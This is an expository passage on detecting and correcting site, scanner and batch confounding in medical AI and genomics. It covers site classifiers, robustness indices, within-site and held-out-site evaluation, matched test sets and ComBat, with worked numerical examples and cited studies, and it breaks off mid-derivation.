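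All of these scores can mistake differences in biology for poor mixing. Bioconductor's *Correction diagnostics* warns that tests of batch proportions are usually too strict unless the batches are replicates with the same composition. In *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024) simulated three samples, one containing two cell types in equal parts and the others containing one type each. With no batch effect, the average LISI was about 1.75, because no cell type occurred in all three samples. When they erased the difference between the cell types, it rose to about 2.75. A correction that erased real biological differences would therefore have scored better than one that preserved them. Calculating LISI separately for each cell type removed the problem.

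### Training a site classifier

A site classifier is a model trained to predict the site from the data or embeddings. It can combine many faint differences, so it often finds traces that the other diagnostics miss. The auditor trains it on some patients, tests it on others and compares its accuracy with that of guessing.

Training and test data have to be split by patient, because embeddings can also identify individual slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven pathology models on nine prostate slides, all from one hospital and each from a different patient. Classifiers identified the slide that a patch came from with 81 to 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. A site classifier tested on slides it was trained on could do well just by recognising them.

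In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict a slide's site from the embeddings of nine models. They used lung cancer slides from five sites and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, was over 90% accurate on the lung slides for most models and almost perfect on the lymph node slides.

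The usual remedy at the time was stain normalisation, the colour adjustment described earlier. Kömen and colleagues applied two widely used normalisation methods to the images before computing the embeddings. For most models, the linear classifier still identified the site with over 80% accuracy on the lung slides and over 97% on the lymph nodes. This matches what Howard and colleagues had found earlier for networks trained directly on images.

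Accuracy fell further for classifiers that compare a patch with its nearest neighbours or with each site's average. Stain normalisation had apparently removed the most prominent part of the hospital trace but left fainter parts. An auditor who had tried only the nearest-neighbour classifier would have overestimated how well the normalisation worked. So a classifier's failure to identify the site is weak evidence that there is no trace, particularly if the classifier is simple or was trained on few patients.

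### The robustness index

A site classifier measures the site trace alone. For a pathology model, it is also useful to know whether similarity between embeddings depends more on the site or on the disease. The robustness index of de Jong and colleagues measures this by counting neighbours. For every patch, it takes the 50 nearest patches and counts those with the same cancer type and those from the same medical centre. The index is the ratio of the two totals:

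R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than centre. Later work, including the PathoROB benchmark, uses a different formula under the same name. It ignores neighbours that match the patch in both cancer type and centre, or in neither, because they don't help show which has more influence. It also leaves out patches from the same slide. The later index is SO / (SO + OS), which lies between 0 and 1. SO is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different cancer type but the same centre.

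The following example applies both formulas to one patch with ten neighbours, under two hypothetical models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer, same centre | 4 | 4 |
| Same cancer, other centre (SO) | 2 | 3 |
| Other cancer, same centre (OS) | 3 | 2 |
| Other cancer, other centre | 1 | 1 |
| First version of the index | 6 / 7 = 0.86 | 7 / 6 = 1.17 |
| Later version of the index | 2 / 5 = 0.40 | 3 / 5 = 0.60 |

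The balance point is 1 in the first version and 0.5 in the later one, so scores from the two are not directly comparable. A score of 0.74, for example, means that centre dominates in the first version but that cancer type dominates in the later one. Ebbert and Della Corte quote results from both without mentioning the change of scale. The 20 models in the later benchmark score from 0.463 to 0.877, so a reader of their summary could easily conclude that none is as robust as the best model in the first study.

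De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on patches from five cancer types. The models' scores ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1. The original Phikon scored 0.84, so newer versions were not always better. Across the ten models, a linear classifier identified the centre with 93 to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83%. Some patches may not contain enough tissue detail to identify the cancer, which would make the cancer type harder to identify than the centre.

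They also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which had samples from all five centres, they looked at the misclassified patches' neighbours of the wrong cancer type. If centre had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model, and it was over 95% for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2.

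### Measuring the margin for every patch

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* identifies a weakness of counting a fixed number of neighbours. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images, the later version of the index used 11 neighbours per patch. For most patches, all 11 neighbours matched the patch in both respects, and the first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest. Only 10 to 46% of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model, and which patches contributed also varied by model.

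The paper's alternative, called CRoMa, searches outwards from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. It then compares their average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a patch is at an average distance of 0.2 from patches of the same tissue type from other centres, and 0.3 from patches of the other type from the same centre, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A positive margin means biology outweighs centre for that patch.

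Of 20 pathology models tested on Camelyon, 13 had a positive median margin. The medians ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. A comparison model trained on ordinary photographs had a median of 0.05, higher than the medians of 11 pathology models. It was slightly worse at telling tumour from normal tissue, but training on pathology images had evidently made many models more sensitive to the centre relative to their sensitivity to the biology.

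Results were better on two other collections, where only one model in one of them had a negative median. But in all three collections, every model had a negative average margin on the worst tenth of patches. A model with a good median can therefore still have a group of patients for whom the centre dominates.

The margin adds little to a simple site classifier when ranking models. On Camelyon, the more accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the centre, the lower the model's median margin (rank correlation −0.94). But the margin also shows which patches are affected. Like the other diagnostics that use site labels, it cannot detect an influence that nobody recorded, and a difference between centres may combine the effects of scanner, staining and patients.

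### When sites have different patients

A site classifier can be accurate because the sites' patients differ, and the most common misreading is to attribute all of its accuracy to machines and laboratories. Take the two hospitals where 80 of 100 patients at A and 20 of 100 at B have the disease, and suppose an embedding encodes the disease perfectly and nothing else. A classifier that assigns every diseased patient to A and every healthy one to B would be right 80% of the time, even if the scans contained no technical trace.

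Running the classifier within one label removes this problem. Among healthy patients only, the classifier cannot use disease to identify the hospital. The brain-scan embeddings described earlier still separated two sites perfectly in this test. Single-cell researchers do the same when they calculate kBET or LISI separately for each cell type. But the hospitals may then have very different numbers of patients. Hospital A has 20 healthy patients and B has 80, so always guessing B would be 80% accurate. Averaging the accuracies for A and B lowers the score for always guessing B to 50%.

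Patients with the same label can differ in age, sex or disease stage. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues trained a network on melanoma slides to separate patients aged 48 or under from those over 78, with 87.5% accuracy. If one hospital treats mostly older patients, a site classifier could identify the hospital from signs of age in their skin. The auditor can reduce this risk by matching patients from different sites on age, sex and stage. To check the matching, the auditor can train a second classifier to predict the site from these characteristics alone. If the matching worked, this classifier should do no better than guessing.

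Measuring the same material twice is better still. Schmitt and colleagues scanned 54 melanoma slides on two types of scanner, and a network recognised the scanner every time, which differences between patients could not explain. They also trained a network that was 97.9% accurate at telling apart slides from four institutions, all scanned on one type of machine. They think slide preparation is the likely cause, but the institutions also had different patients. The tests were small, some with only about ten slides per group.

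Even carefully selected slides can differ biologically between sites. Kömen and colleagues chose lung slides with similar diagnoses at all five sites, but 11 of the 38 slides from one site came from patients with stage IIIB cancer, while three other sites had no stage IIIB cases. They acknowledge that unknown biological differences may account for part of the site trace.

If matching makes the trace disappear, the classifier was probably detecting differences between patients, and a batch correction would remove real information about them. A model could still use such a trace as a shortcut. For example, if the hospital with older patients also supplied most of the cancers, the model could rely on age to predict cancer.

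### Traces that a model does not use

An accurate site classifier shows that an embedding contains information about the site, but a disease model may not use it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that depends only on the hospital and one that depends only on the disease. A site classifier would be perfect, but a disease classifier that gives the first number a weight of zero would make the same prediction for a patient at any hospital.

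Moving a patient from one hospital to another changes a linear classifier's score by w · δ, where w is the list of weights and δ is the change in the embedding. The score can stay the same even when δ is large, and a small δ can matter if the classifier puts large weights on the dimensions that changed.

In an experiment by Kömen and colleagues, the embeddings always contained a hospital trace, but it did serious damage only when hospital and cancer were strongly associated in the training data. They trained linear classifiers to recognise cancer in patches from the two Dutch hospitals, using four training sets in which Cramér's V between hospital and cancer was 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The test patches always had the opposite association, with all the cancers from the hospital that had supplied fewer or no cancers in the confounded training sets. Accuracy was above 90% when V was 0, considerably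 lower at 0.67 and below chance at 1.

More recent models such as Virchow and UNI generally had a stronger hospital trace than older ones, yet they were slightly more accurate at intermediate levels of V. They may also have encoded the cancer more clearly, which would make a classifier less likely to rely on the hospital.

The balance between the two signals does help predict how vulnerable a model is. In a similar experiment with the 20 models, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* reports that those with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the confounding increased. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on centres in the training data, and between 0.64 and 0.85 on new ones. These figures describe what happens to embeddings when a shortcut is available, so they cannot establish whether a particular disease classifier has used one.

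Of the seven models that Ebbert and Della Corte tested on prostate slides, HistoEncoder had the strongest slide trace, with 90% accuracy in identifying the slide. It was also the best at grading tissue on slides absent from its classifier's training data, at 60%, compared with 47% for Virchow2, which had one of the weakest slide traces. A weaker trace therefore does not always mean a better model. However, HistoEncoder may have led because it was the only one of the seven trained specifically on prostate tissue, and nine slides are too few for a firm conclusion.

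## Testing whether a model relies on site or device

Being able to predict the site accurately from a disease model's output is not evidence that the model relies on the site. A classifier can do this even with the output of an untrained network. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, compared three brain-MRI networks with the same architecture on scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), site classifiers scored 0.948 and 0.926 on the outputs of the two pretrained networks, and 0.956 on the output of the third, which had random weights. A site classifier scored 0.95 on raw scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. Rahbar recommends reporting the untrained network and the raw input as controls with every test of this kind.

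A strong trace can also occur alongside poor performance without causing it. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that classifiers identified the scanner almost perfectly (0.990 on average) among images of a single type of white blood cell, and that models that name cell types did far worse on images from other sources. The trace is a plausible cause of the worse performance, but these results don't establish that it is. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) compared 13 representations of liver MRI scans and found no link between how strongly a representation encoded the scanner and how well a model built on it performed on a new scanner.

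The auditor therefore has to test the predictions themselves, and the choice of test matters. In the earlier example, 80% of the patients at hospital A and 20% of those at hospital B have the disease, and a shadow appears on the scans of 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones. Suppose one model uses only the hospital, another uses only the shadow, and a third combines the two to estimate the probability of disease. Their AUROCs would be:

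| Test | Hospital only | Hospital and shadow | Shadow only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of both hospitals (V = 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Within each hospital | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| New hospital whose scans all resemble A's | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both hospitals, half the patients diseased in each (V = 0) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The only model that doesn't use the hospital comes last on a random split but first in the bottom row, where the hospital-only model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The combined model does badly there because it ranks every patient from A above every patient from B. The two middle rows don't show this fault because raising all of one hospital's scores equally doesn't change the ranking within that hospital.

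### Scoring within each site

The easiest test to run needs only the existing predictions and the site of each scan. AUROC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one, which makes 10,000 pairs in the example. In 6,400 of these, the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, so a model can rank all of them correctly by recognising the hospital. Another 3,200 pairs compare two patients from the same hospital. An AUROC calculated separately for each hospital uses only those pairs, so recognising the hospital does not raise it. Accuracy within each hospital is not a substitute, because the hospital-only model still scores 80%.

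The best-known case is a pneumonia model that recognised metal tokens on X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new X-rays from both hospitals together, its AUROC was 0.931. Within Mount Sinai it was 0.805 and within NIH 0.733, about the same as for models trained on each hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). Combining the data had raised the overall AUROC without improving diagnosis at either hospital. Ranking the X-rays only by which hospital they came from gave an AUROC of 0.861.

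They attribute the difference in prevalence partly to the patients, since most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling probably contributed too, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia whenever a radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility.

A model scored separately on each hospital can still benefit from recognising a device, because one hospital may contain several batches. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in machines only by looking through the images by hand,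 so an auditor should score the model separately for each device and department where the records allow it.

Small sites make these scores noisy. One of the three scanners in the liver study had only five patients without substantial fibrosis, too few for a reliable AUROC on that question. Pritha and colleagues instead used a concordance index that combines all the scanners:

C = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

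The index is the share of patient pairs that the model orders correctly by stage of fibrosis, with a tie in its scores counting as half. Both patients in a pair come from the same scanner but have different stages of fibrosis. Guessing gives an index of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The index was chosen before it was calculated for any model, so it could not be picked to favour a particular one.

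### Holding out whole sites

Within-site scores still come from sites that supplied training data. To estimate performance elsewhere, an auditor can train the model without one site, test it on that site, and repeat this for each site. Zech and colleagues tested their combined model on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's patient network, and its AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The score of 0.931 was misleading, but there is no sign that combining the two hospitals' data made the model worse in Indiana, where models trained on Mount Sinai or NIH data alone scored 0.756 and 0.725.

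For collections with many sites, Howard and colleagues proposed site-preserved cross-validation. They divided the cancer slides into three parts, keeping each site's slides together so that no site contributed to both training and testing. Random assignment of sites could put most cases of a rare label in one part, so they used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to find the assignment that spread the labels most evenly. This balanced the labels perfectly for 32 of 58 prediction tasks and left serious imbalances in seven, all in colorectal cancer.

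Across the 58 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.069 lower than with ordinary cross-validation. Of the 56 characteristics that had been predictable, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. The effect varied widely:

| Predicted characteristic | Ordinary cross-validation | Site-preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
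| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Models could still predict most characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue. Tumour grade in head and neck cancer, for example, was as predictable as before. Patients' ancestry differs greatly between hospitals, so a model could guess it from the site signature. Howard and colleagues looked for evidence of this in slides from the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Under ordinary cross-validation, models more often misclassified tissue from its European patients as African. The check involved only 20 patients, three of them European.

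Site-preserved cross-validation can also hide a real relationship if it occurs at only one site, because a model trained without that site cannot learn it. Some of the scores far below 0.5 are probably noise, since several of the mutations were rare.

A model may perform worse at a new site because the images look unfamiliar or were processed incorrectly, so a fall in performance does not prove that it used a shortcut. In the liver study, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on one scanner in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.171 when it was trained without data from that scanner. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the forest usually scored patients without cirrhosis higher than patients with it. Pritha and colleagues traced the gap to a software error that had left the image of the liver empty in 115 of 460 examinations. Ordinary cross-validation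 had hidden the error because the forest was trained and tested on scans from the same scanner with the same fault. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the features of one scanner at a time, performance in ordinary cross-validation again barely changed.

Holding out scanners also changed which model looked better. The forest and a deep network did about equally well when the training data included images from the test scanner, but on held-out scanners the network's concordance index was 0.646 and the forest's was 0.085 lower. Developers can still bias such a test by using data from the held-out site while they design the model. Pritha and colleagues acknowledge that they checked earlier versions of both models on one of the three scanners, so the network's score may be somewhat too high.

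### When the new site shares the old confounding

Holding out a site removes only the associations that the new site lacks. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built COVID-19 detectors in a way that was common early in the pandemic. Developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so V between source and label was 1. Their 408 positive images came originally from scientific publications and other online sources, and their more than 112,000 negative images came from NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

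DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models transferred no better. Many of the published images probably showed obvious disease, whereas some infected patients in Valencia had normal X-rays, so they tried counting only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted. Performance also dropped sharply when they trained on the Valencia data and tested on the original collections. The Valencia data came from a single region, but its positive and negative images still came from separate repositories covering different periods.

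The performance that the models kept at new hospitals may also have come from spurious signals. In both sets of hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If infection rates differ between men and women everywhere, a model that recognises sex will keep some of its accuracy at every new hospital. The models also relied on the patient's position in the frame, which differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues judged that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure each feature's contribution.

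Medical treatment can create a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A model that detects drains will do well wherever doctors use them, but it will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Adding more hospitals to the test would not expose this failure. An auditor would have to score the model separately on patients with and without drains.

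AUROC at a new hospital also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Suppose the hospital in the third row of the first table has scans that resemble A's but a disease rate of 20%, like B's. The combined model would still have an AUROC of 0.75, but it would give a patient with no shadow a 57% chance of disease when the true figure is 8%.

### Test sets in which site and label are independent

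A more direct test removes the association between site and label from the test data without changing the model. The auditor can subsample the test cases, as described earlier, or keep them all and give more weight to uncommon combinations of site and label. In the example, each of A's 20 healthy patients would count four times as much as each of its 80 diseased ones. Weighting uses every scan, but the result still depends heavily on those 20 patients.

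Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, extended this to many confounders at once. They trained a network to find hip fractures in X-rays, 3% of which showed one. Separate models could also predict all 19 of the patient and hospital variables they tried from the image, including the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. They then kept the 207 X-rays with fractures in the test set and chose a similar number without fractures, matching the two groups on more and more variables:

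| Test set | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All test X-rays | 0.78 |
| Random selection, no matching | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test, the model did no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). An auditor who had checked only age and sex would have found nothing wrong.

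Matching could make any fracture model look bad by selecting unusually difficult cases. Badgeley and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on another team's hip fracture model, which kept its AUROC of 0.99 on the fully matched test set. That team's data had fewer variables to match on, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that a model can pass this kind of test.

The same approach works outside imaging. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers tried to detect infection from recordings of coughs and speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. As part of the UK government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom tested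 positive. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 on a random split. The AUROC fell to 0.619 when they matched infected and uninfected people in the test set on age, gender and reported symptoms.

The confounding here came from recruitment. Most participants had taken a test because they felt ill, which strengthened the association between symptoms and infection. The correlation was 0.66 among those enrolled, compared with an estimated 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. Training and test sets shared this bias, so an ordinary held-out test could not detect it. Training on matched data barely helped, giving 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on a later one. This suggests that the recordings contained little else for a model to learn.

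Unlike a scanner, a cough can be an effect of the disease, so the fall from 0.846 does not mean that everything the classifier detected was spurious. Matching on symptoms measures what the audio adds to a questionnaire. In a simulated general population, a classifier using only symptoms and demographic details scored 0.757, the audio classifier scored 0.733 and the two combined scored 0.787.

Some of the remaining 0.619 may come from confounders that nobody recorded, such as background noise. In an exploratory analysis, Coppock and colleagues removed the matched cases that a classifier could get right from a deliberately crude representation of the audio. Performance on the rest fell to chance. But removing cases that one classifier gets right tends to lower another's score even without confounding, so this is weak evidence of unrecorded confounders.

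### Inputs that should contain no diagnosis

Matching needs a record of each confounder, but negative controls can expose one that nobody recorded. In the ovarian cancer data, the noise region of the spectrum served as a negative control. In an X-ray, the border of the image could serve the same purpose. If a model trained only on the borders predicts the disease, the data contain a shortcut.

Sites can leave such traces across most of an image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because of the metal tokens. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because the network could also identify it from many other regions.

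A negative control can also be a property of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond only to one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast. If that property is unrelated to COVID-19 in a collection of X-rays, such a model should have an AUROC of 0.50. In COVIDx, an early public collection, the sharpness and contrast models both scored above 0.50. The models detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

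To test whether a disease model uses such a shortcut, an auditor can change the suspicious part of an image and see whether the prediction changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds, which showed that the models relied on positioning.

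The random patches matter because any edited image looks slightly unnatural, and the editing itself may change a model's output. Blanking out the lungs is riskier because the result is unlike anything in the training data. Borders can also contain medical information. For example, text marking an X-ray as portable indicates that the patient may have been too ill to move.

### How much of the performance site alone explains

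Auditors can also estimate how much of a model's performance could be due to site, using only its predictions on the test set. In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing performance into a part that the confounders can explain and a part independent of them. One way to do this is to predict the label from site alone, from the model's output alone and from both together, then compare the share of the label's variation (R²) that each explains.

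In the two-hospital example, hospital alone explains V² = 0.36 of the variation. Suppose a model's output alone explains 0.45, and output and hospital together explain 0.50. The output then adds 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14 to what hospital explains. The other 0.45 − 0.14 = 0.31 that the output explains overlaps with what hospital explains.

The overlap may not come from a shortcut. A perfect disease detector would explain all of the variation, and 0.36 of it would still overlap with the hospital, because disease and hospital are correlated. The 0.14 is more useful because it measures what the model contributes beyond the site. For the hip fracture model, hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that.

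### Training at several levels of confounding

The most telling test, and the most expensive, trains the same kind of model repeatedly while changing only the association between site and label. Any consistent change in performance must then come from that association. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
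|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospitals differed more, the model scored higher in the usual test and lower in Indiana. Only the balanced model performed about equally well in both. V is just 0.22 in the most extreme sets because pneumonia is rare, but ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.76. The Indiana scores have wide confidence intervals, so their overall pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

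Gene expression classifiers behave similarly. Researchers used two sets of breast tumours to predict whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors. When both labels occurred in similar proportions in each batch, training on one batch and testing on another lowered the median accuracy by at most six percentage points. They then took all the receptor-negative training samples from one batch and all the receptor-positive ones from the other. The classifiers did well on new samples with the same combinations of batch and label, but much worse on combinations missing from the training data.

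In *Evaluating supervised and unsupervised background noise correction in human gut microbiome data*, Briscoe, Balliu and colleagues (2022) searched for bacteria associated with colorectal cancer and varied the confounding by gradually replacing the healthy participants of one study with those of another. The number of probable false associations rose steadily, reaching 42 when all the healthy participants came from the second study. They also point out that confounding can lower a predictor's accuracy if the technical variable is associated with disease in one part of the data and with health in another.

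*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent experiment of this kind on pathology models. It classified whole slides, which is closer to clinical use than classifying small patches of tissue, as Kömen and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. A foundation model turned each patch of a slide into an embedding, and a second network, called an aggregator, combined the embeddings into one prediction. Carretero and colleagues tested six foundation models with two aggregators on four data sets, each with two labels and two medical centres. The aggregators were ABMIL, which takes a weighted average of the patch embeddings, and TransMIL, which also models how the patches relate to one another.

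For each combination, they trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with the same number of slides, and always tested them at V = 0. They used five-fold cross-validation and drew ten random training sets at each level of V. A classifier that relied entirely on the centre would have a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) of 50% on this test. Accuracy fell as V rose across models and data sets, and the drop was substantial for most combinations.

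They summarised each combination by the area under its curve of balanced accuracy against V, which is roughly its average balanced accuracy over the five levels of V. ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL for five of the six models, and the average difference over all six was 1.18 points in ABMIL's favour, so the aggregator also affects how much the centre matters.

They then repeated the experiment with ComBat, the genomic batch correction mentioned earlier, applied to the embeddings. The last two columns show its effect on the 12 combinations of model and aggregator for each data set:

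| Data set and task | Score without ComBat | Combinations improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4SKIN, benign or malignant skin tumour | 81.9 to 88.6 | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |
| CAMELYON16, cancer in lymph nodes | 54.7 to 79.1 | 9 of 12 | +1.6 |
| TCGA-BRCA, two types of breast cancer | 59.2 to 90.5 | 1 of 12 | −2.3 |
| TCGA-NSCLC, two types of lung cancer | 62.3 to 83.8 | 2 of 12 | −0.9 |

ComBat lowered the score in 34 of the 48 combinations, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. ComBat may have removed signs of disease, failed to remove the centre trace, or both. The score is not enough to tell which, because it combines general accuracy with resistance to confounding. For example, a model with 70% accuracy at every level of V scores 70, and so does a model whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% as V increases. At V = 1, no correction that uses only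 the training slides can separate signs of disease from the centre trace.

The data sets were also small once Carretero and colleagues had restricted them to two centres. The breast cancer set had only 39 slides of its rarer type.

The models' embeddings only partly predicted these results. CONCH and KEEP, which learned from images paired with text, had the weakest centre traces relative to the biology. Both did very well on the two TCGA data sets, but on the lymph node slides KEEP with ABMIL scored 54.8, the lowest of the six models with that aggregator. ComBat raised that score by 5.1 points but lowered the same combination's score by 8.5 points on the breast cancer slides, where KEEP had been among the most robust models without correction.

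## Correcting for recorded sites and devices

When the records show which site or device each scan came from, an auditor can include the site in the statistical model, subtract each site's average from its scans, or apply ComBat. None of these methods can separate site from disease when V is 1. When site and disease are partly confounded, the methods give different answers, and some need a diagnosis that a new patient does not yet have.

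### Centring and adjusting for site

This example uses hospitals A and B again, with V = 0.6 and one scan feature. Disease adds 1 to the feature, hospital A's scanner adds 2, and there is no noise.

| | Patients | Raw value | After subtracting each hospital's average | After subtracting a site effect estimated with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 80 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A, healthy | 20 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
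| B, diseased | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B, healthy | 80 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Average gap between diseased and healthy | | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1 |

The raw gap is more than twice the true effect because hospital A scanned most of the diseased patients. Centring, which subtracts each hospital's average (2.8 at A, 0.2 at B), makes the gap too small. A's average is high partly because 80% of its patients are ill, so subtracting it removes part of the disease effect along with the scanner effect. With any number of hospitals, centring leaves 1 − V² times the true effect, here 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. It is therefore harmless only when the labels are balanced across the hospitals.

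Centring also creates a new difference between the hospitals. Healthy patients now average −0.8 at A and −0.2 at B, although the scanner effect had made readings higher at A than at B. The two hospitals' overall averages match, so a site classifier that compares them finds no difference. It would find the gap of 0.6 if it were run on healthy patients only.

A regression that includes both label and site avoids this:

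feature = α + d × label + s × site + noise

Both hospitals have diseased and healthy patients, so the regression can separate the two effects, and it gives s = 2 and d = 1. Subtracting 2 from every scan from A gives the last column of the table. The hospitals' averages still differ in that column (0.8 and 0.2), as they should, because A has more patients with the disease. A site classifier could therefore still do better than chance after this perfect correction, and an auditor who keeps correcting until the classifier fails will also remove some of the disease signal.

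Genomics researchers who test one gene at a time can leave the readings as they are, include the batch as a covariate in the regression and report d. This is less useful for a predictive model. If a developer adds the hospital as an input, the model learns that patients at A are usually ill, which is the shortcut the correction is meant to remove. Fortin, Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites*, cite evidence that the standard ways of including confounders in predictions from brain scans do no better than ignoring them. Developers therefore tend to correct the features before they train the model.

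### How ComBat works

ComBat describes one feature of one scan as

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

where α is the feature's overall level, X lists the patient's covariates, such as age and sex, and β gives their effects. The site adds γ to the feature and multiplies the random variation ε by δ. Every feature has its own γ and δ at every site. ComBat estimates them and reverses them:

corrected y = (y − α − Xβ − γ*) / δ* + α + Xβ

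The correction subtracts the effects of the covariates in X before rescaling and adds them back afterwards, so it does not remove them. To protect the label, the analyst has to include it in X.

The asterisks mark estimates that ComBat has pulled towards the site's average across all features. To make the features comparable, it first subtracts each one's overall level and covariate effects and divides by its standard deviation. It then assumes that a site's shifts follow a normal distribution across features, with mean m and variance τ², and that the variances δ² follow an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. It estimates the parameters of both distributions from the data, which is why statisticians call the method empirical Bayes. For a feature with an observed shift g in a site with n scans, the estimate is

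γ* = w × g + (1 − w) × m, with w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ²)

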